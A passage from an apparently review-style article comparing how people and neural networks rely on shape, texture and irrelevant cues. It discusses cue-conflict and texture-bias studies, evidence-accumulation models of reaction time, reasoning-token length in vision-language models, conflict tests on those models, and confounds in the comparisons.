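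They also tested whether a network would keep a preference for shape learned earlier. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet pictures altered to encourage the use of shape, and trained it on the new objects. It used shape more than the ordinary network did, but still favoured the other cue when that cue was more predictive, even when the researchers froze 49 of its 50 layers. They conclude that people's preference for shape comes partly from cognitive limits, not just from what people have seen.

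### Whether the tests could detect a hidden association

Malhotra and colleagues report which categories people chose, but not how long they took to choose. Their results rule out a strong association with the patch, segment and size cues, but not a weak one.

Schmidt and Dark's flanker experiments give an idea of how weak such an association might be. The 56 per cent success rate in their cue-only test corresponds to odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or 1.27. Suppose a cue in the object experiments multiplied the odds of its category against each of the other four by the same amount. Accuracy with the cue alone would then be

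1.27 ÷ (1.27 + 4) = 24 per cent.

The last test included 250 cue-only answers, ten from each of 25 people, so an average would have to reach about 25 per cent to differ reliably from chance. The test would therefore probably have missed an association as strong as the one with the flankers, and some observed averages were as high as 24 per cent.

Comparing congruent and conflict images would not have helped much. For a person who gets 80 per cent right from shape alone, the same association would raise accuracy to about 84 per cent on congruent images and lower it to 79 per cent on conflict images. With 250 answers for each kind of image, that gap could easily arise by chance.

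The experiment without shape was more sensitive because each group gave 750 test answers. The 17.5 per cent average for the patch is good evidence against even this weak association, but the 21.5 per cent for segment colour does not clearly rule it out.

### The claim that networks favour texture

The preference for non-shape cues is consistent with an influential 2018 claim, based on tests with cue-conflict images, that networks trained on ImageNet favour texture. According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), people classified these images almost exclusively by shape, whereas the networks had a texture bias of 57 to 83 per cent, depending on their architecture.

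Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Like Kim and colleagues, they object that the images do not separate the two cues cleanly. They add that the texture filled the background, so the images gave the networks more texture than shape. The people in the 2018 study answered by clicking on icons showing the outlines of objects, which may have steered them towards shape.

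Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, instead of making cues conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They tested 20 people and 12 networks using 800 photographs from 16 categories. People saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of category names. To disrupt an object's overall shape, the researchers cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Using a 6-by-6 grid also disrupted the shapes of the object's parts. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

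| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| Vision transformer, CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

People and these networks all scored between 93 and 97 per cent on the original photographs, so ordinary accuracy showed little of these differences.

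Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mostly on local shape. However, they did not alter shape and texture equally strongly, which weakens the comparison. By their own measures, shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left about 18 per cent of the shape information, while the filter left about 52 per cent of the texture. Accuracy might have fallen much further if the filter had removed texture as thoroughly as the shuffling removed shape.

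Comparing people and networks on the same alteration is safer. When the filter reduced texture, the standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy, whereas people lost 2 per cent. That network therefore relied more on texture than people did, as the 2018 study claimed, even if it relied more on local shape than on texture. The same architecture lost 13 per cent with modern training, and the caption-trained CLIP network lost only 5 per cent, so the gap between networks and people is not fixed.

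The features a network relies on also depend on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 relied more on texture when trained on satellite and aerial images, and more on colour when trained on medical images, than networks trained on everyday photographs did. *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022) reduced pictures to one feature at a time and found that both people and networks did best with shape on a data set in which shape distinguished the classes.

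### Counterparts of reaction time in a model

A standard image classifier performs the same computation on every picture, so its running time does not show how hard a picture was. Its output probabilities are the simplest substitute, but to compare them with people's response times, researchers need a model of how evidence turns into a response.

#### Evidence accumulation

*An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues, 2024) combines a convolutional network with an evidence-accumulation model. The network computes from each picture how fast evidence builds up for each possible answer. The model's reaction time is the time until the evidence for one answer reaches the threshold, plus a constant for seeing and moving.

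The researchers used data from 75 people who had played an online flanker game, in which the player reports which way the central bird in a group is facing and ignores the others. They fitted a separate model to 25,000 trials from each person. On trials kept back for testing, the correlation between the models and the people was 0.99 for average response time and 0.77 for the congruency effect. On conflict trials, however, people made more mistakes when they answered quickly, while the models made more when they answered slowly.

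Jaffe and colleagues also trained 75 networks of the same design to report the bird's direction, using no data on how people had responded. These networks were as accurate on conflict pictures as on congruent ones, but less confident. People were slower on conflict pictures and made more mistakes, so in this game accuracy showed the interference in people but not in the networks.

The networks may have learned to use the direction of the surrounding birds as a spurious cue. The birds could face in four directions, but the surrounding birds faced the same way as the central one on about half of the trials, compared with a quarter if the directions had been unrelated. If the conflicting directions were equally common, the central bird was about three times as likely to face the same way as its neighbours as to face any other given direction. The researchers did not train a network on unrelated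 directions, so the lower confidence could instead have arisen because the networks did not fully separate the central bird from its neighbours.

The analysis of the models' internal activity supports the distinction between encoding a cue and using it. In the models fitted to people, how accurately a probe could read the direction of the surrounding birds did not predict how much those birds affected the answers. The overlap between the internal directions for the surrounding birds and those for the central bird predicted the effect on accuracy, but not the effect on response time.

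#### Reasoning length

Some language models generate intermediate text before they answer, and can generate more for harder questions. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) measured the length of this text in tokens (words or parts of words). The models had to say whether a picture contained a red letter T. In the easy pictures, the other letters were black Ts. In the hard ones, they were red Ls and black Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone identified the target.

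When the target was present in a hard display, GPT-5.5 used about five more tokens for each additional letter, but in easy displays its token count hardly changed. People's response times follow the same pattern, and their correlation with GPT-5.5's token counts was 0.73 across 16 matched conditions. The correlation was only 0.21 for Claude Opus 4.8, which set its own amount of reasoning and typically answered correctly with about five tokens.

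Wick reports that the models reversed one human pattern. People take longer per letter to establish that a target is absent than to find one (25.7 against 9.2 milliseconds), but GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens per letter when the target was absent (2.9 against 5.0). In Wick's search for a black T among black Ls, however, GPT-5.5 showed the human pattern, using 12.5 tokens per letter when the target was absent and 3.8 when it was present.

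None of these searches included a newly learned irrelevant cue. An experimenter could look for one by comparing the length of a model's reasoning on congruent and conflict pictures. Equal lengths would be weak evidence against an association, because a model may answer with almost no reasoning. The number of tokens also depends on how wordy the model is after training.

### Conflict tests on vision-language models

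Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, tested 47 models that answer questions about pictures. Some of the tests were flanker tasks. Others were Stroop tasks, in which the model has to name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. A third kind put a misleading label on a photograph, such as "skateboard" on a tennis racket. Average accuracy was 85.2 per cent when the two sources of information agreed and 56.7 per cent when they conflicted. In harder tasks that combined several pieces of conflicting information, average accuracy fell from 63.4 to 29.7 per cent.

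These tests measure associations that the models learned in pretraining. A model that answers "skateboard" had already learned what the word means, and labels in pictures usually name the object correctly. The tests do not show how readily the model would learn a new association, such as one between a corner square and a zero. The interference also changed many answers, so it was much stronger than a typical hidden association.

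Larger models were about equally accurate on congruent and conflict versions of the simpler tasks. People also overcome conflict better when they have more time to respond, so Wang and colleagues treat a model's size as analogous to a person's response time. The analogy is loose because larger models usually differ from smaller ones in their training as well, whereas an experimenter can give the same person more or less time.

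In the harder tasks, small models scored at chance, while larger ones scored below chance on pictures with conflicting information. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of real conflict processing and against superficial shortcuts. The below-chance scores show that the irrelevant information influenced the larger models, but a model that had learned a shortcut would also score below chance on these pictures.

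The conflict can still affect a large model even when accuracy is equal. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, showed 13 models pictures of two coloured words and asked for both ink colours. People do better on a conflict item if the previous item was also a conflict, and Hu tested for the same effect by recording the log probability of the second colour. In 12 of the 13 models, that log probability was higher after a conflicting first word than after a congruent one.

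One of those 12 was Qwen2.5 VL 32B, which had 100 per cent accuracy in every condition, so the log probabilities showed an effect that accuracy could not. The cause is less certain. Hu acknowledges that a conflicting first word may make it clearer that the model should name the ink and not read the word.

### Confounds in the comparisons

The table lists other differences between people and networks that could produce these results, and how far the experiments control for them.

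| Difference | How it could affect the results | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Prior experience | People have used shape to recognise objects all their lives | Malhotra and colleagues pretrained a network to use shape, but could not reproduce a lifetime of experience |
| Number of exposures | People saw 300 to 500 training images; networks trained repeatedly on 2,000 | None in the object experiments |
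| Instructions | People may look for the wrong feature, and a language model may misunderstand the task | Malhotra and colleagues told some people what to look for |
| Attention | People can overlook part of a picture that a network processes | Longer viewing times and a test of whether people could see the patches |
| Measure | Choices can miss effects that probabilities or response times reveal | Jaffe and colleagues modelled response times, and Hu recorded log probabilities |

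Most of these confounds do not explain the difference in learning small local cues. People failed to learn the patch and segment cues whether or not shape was present, and even when they knew what to look for. Control experiments with a viewing time of a tenth of a second gave the same result. The number of exposures remains a confound, because a single pass through the networks' training set contains nearly seven times as many images as each person saw in the main experiments, and the networks trained until they stopped improving. The experiments therefore support the difference well for typical amounts of training, but not for the case where people and networks receive the same amount.

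Prior experience is a more serious problem for any general claim that people use shape and networks do not. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) cites earlier work in which pretrained networks grouped new objects by shape rather than colour, and simple networks learned a preference for shape from very few examples. Burgert and colleagues also show that training can remove much of the difference between networks and people in how much they rely on texture and local shape.

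Despite their differences, people and networks both often rely on one feature when two predict the category, although the choice-based tests of people could have missed weak learning of the other. Both can also respond to irrelevant information in ways that accuracy does not reflect. Such information affected people's response times in Schmidt and Dark's experiments and the confidence of the networks trained on the bird game.

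It is still unclear whether people and networks learn new hidden associations of similar strength, because none of these comparisons taught both the same irrelevant cue and then measured response times in people and log-odds in networks. The correlated-flanker task would suit such an experiment. A network could train on the same letter displays as people, in the same order and number, and both could then take a test in which the flankers no longer predicted the answer.
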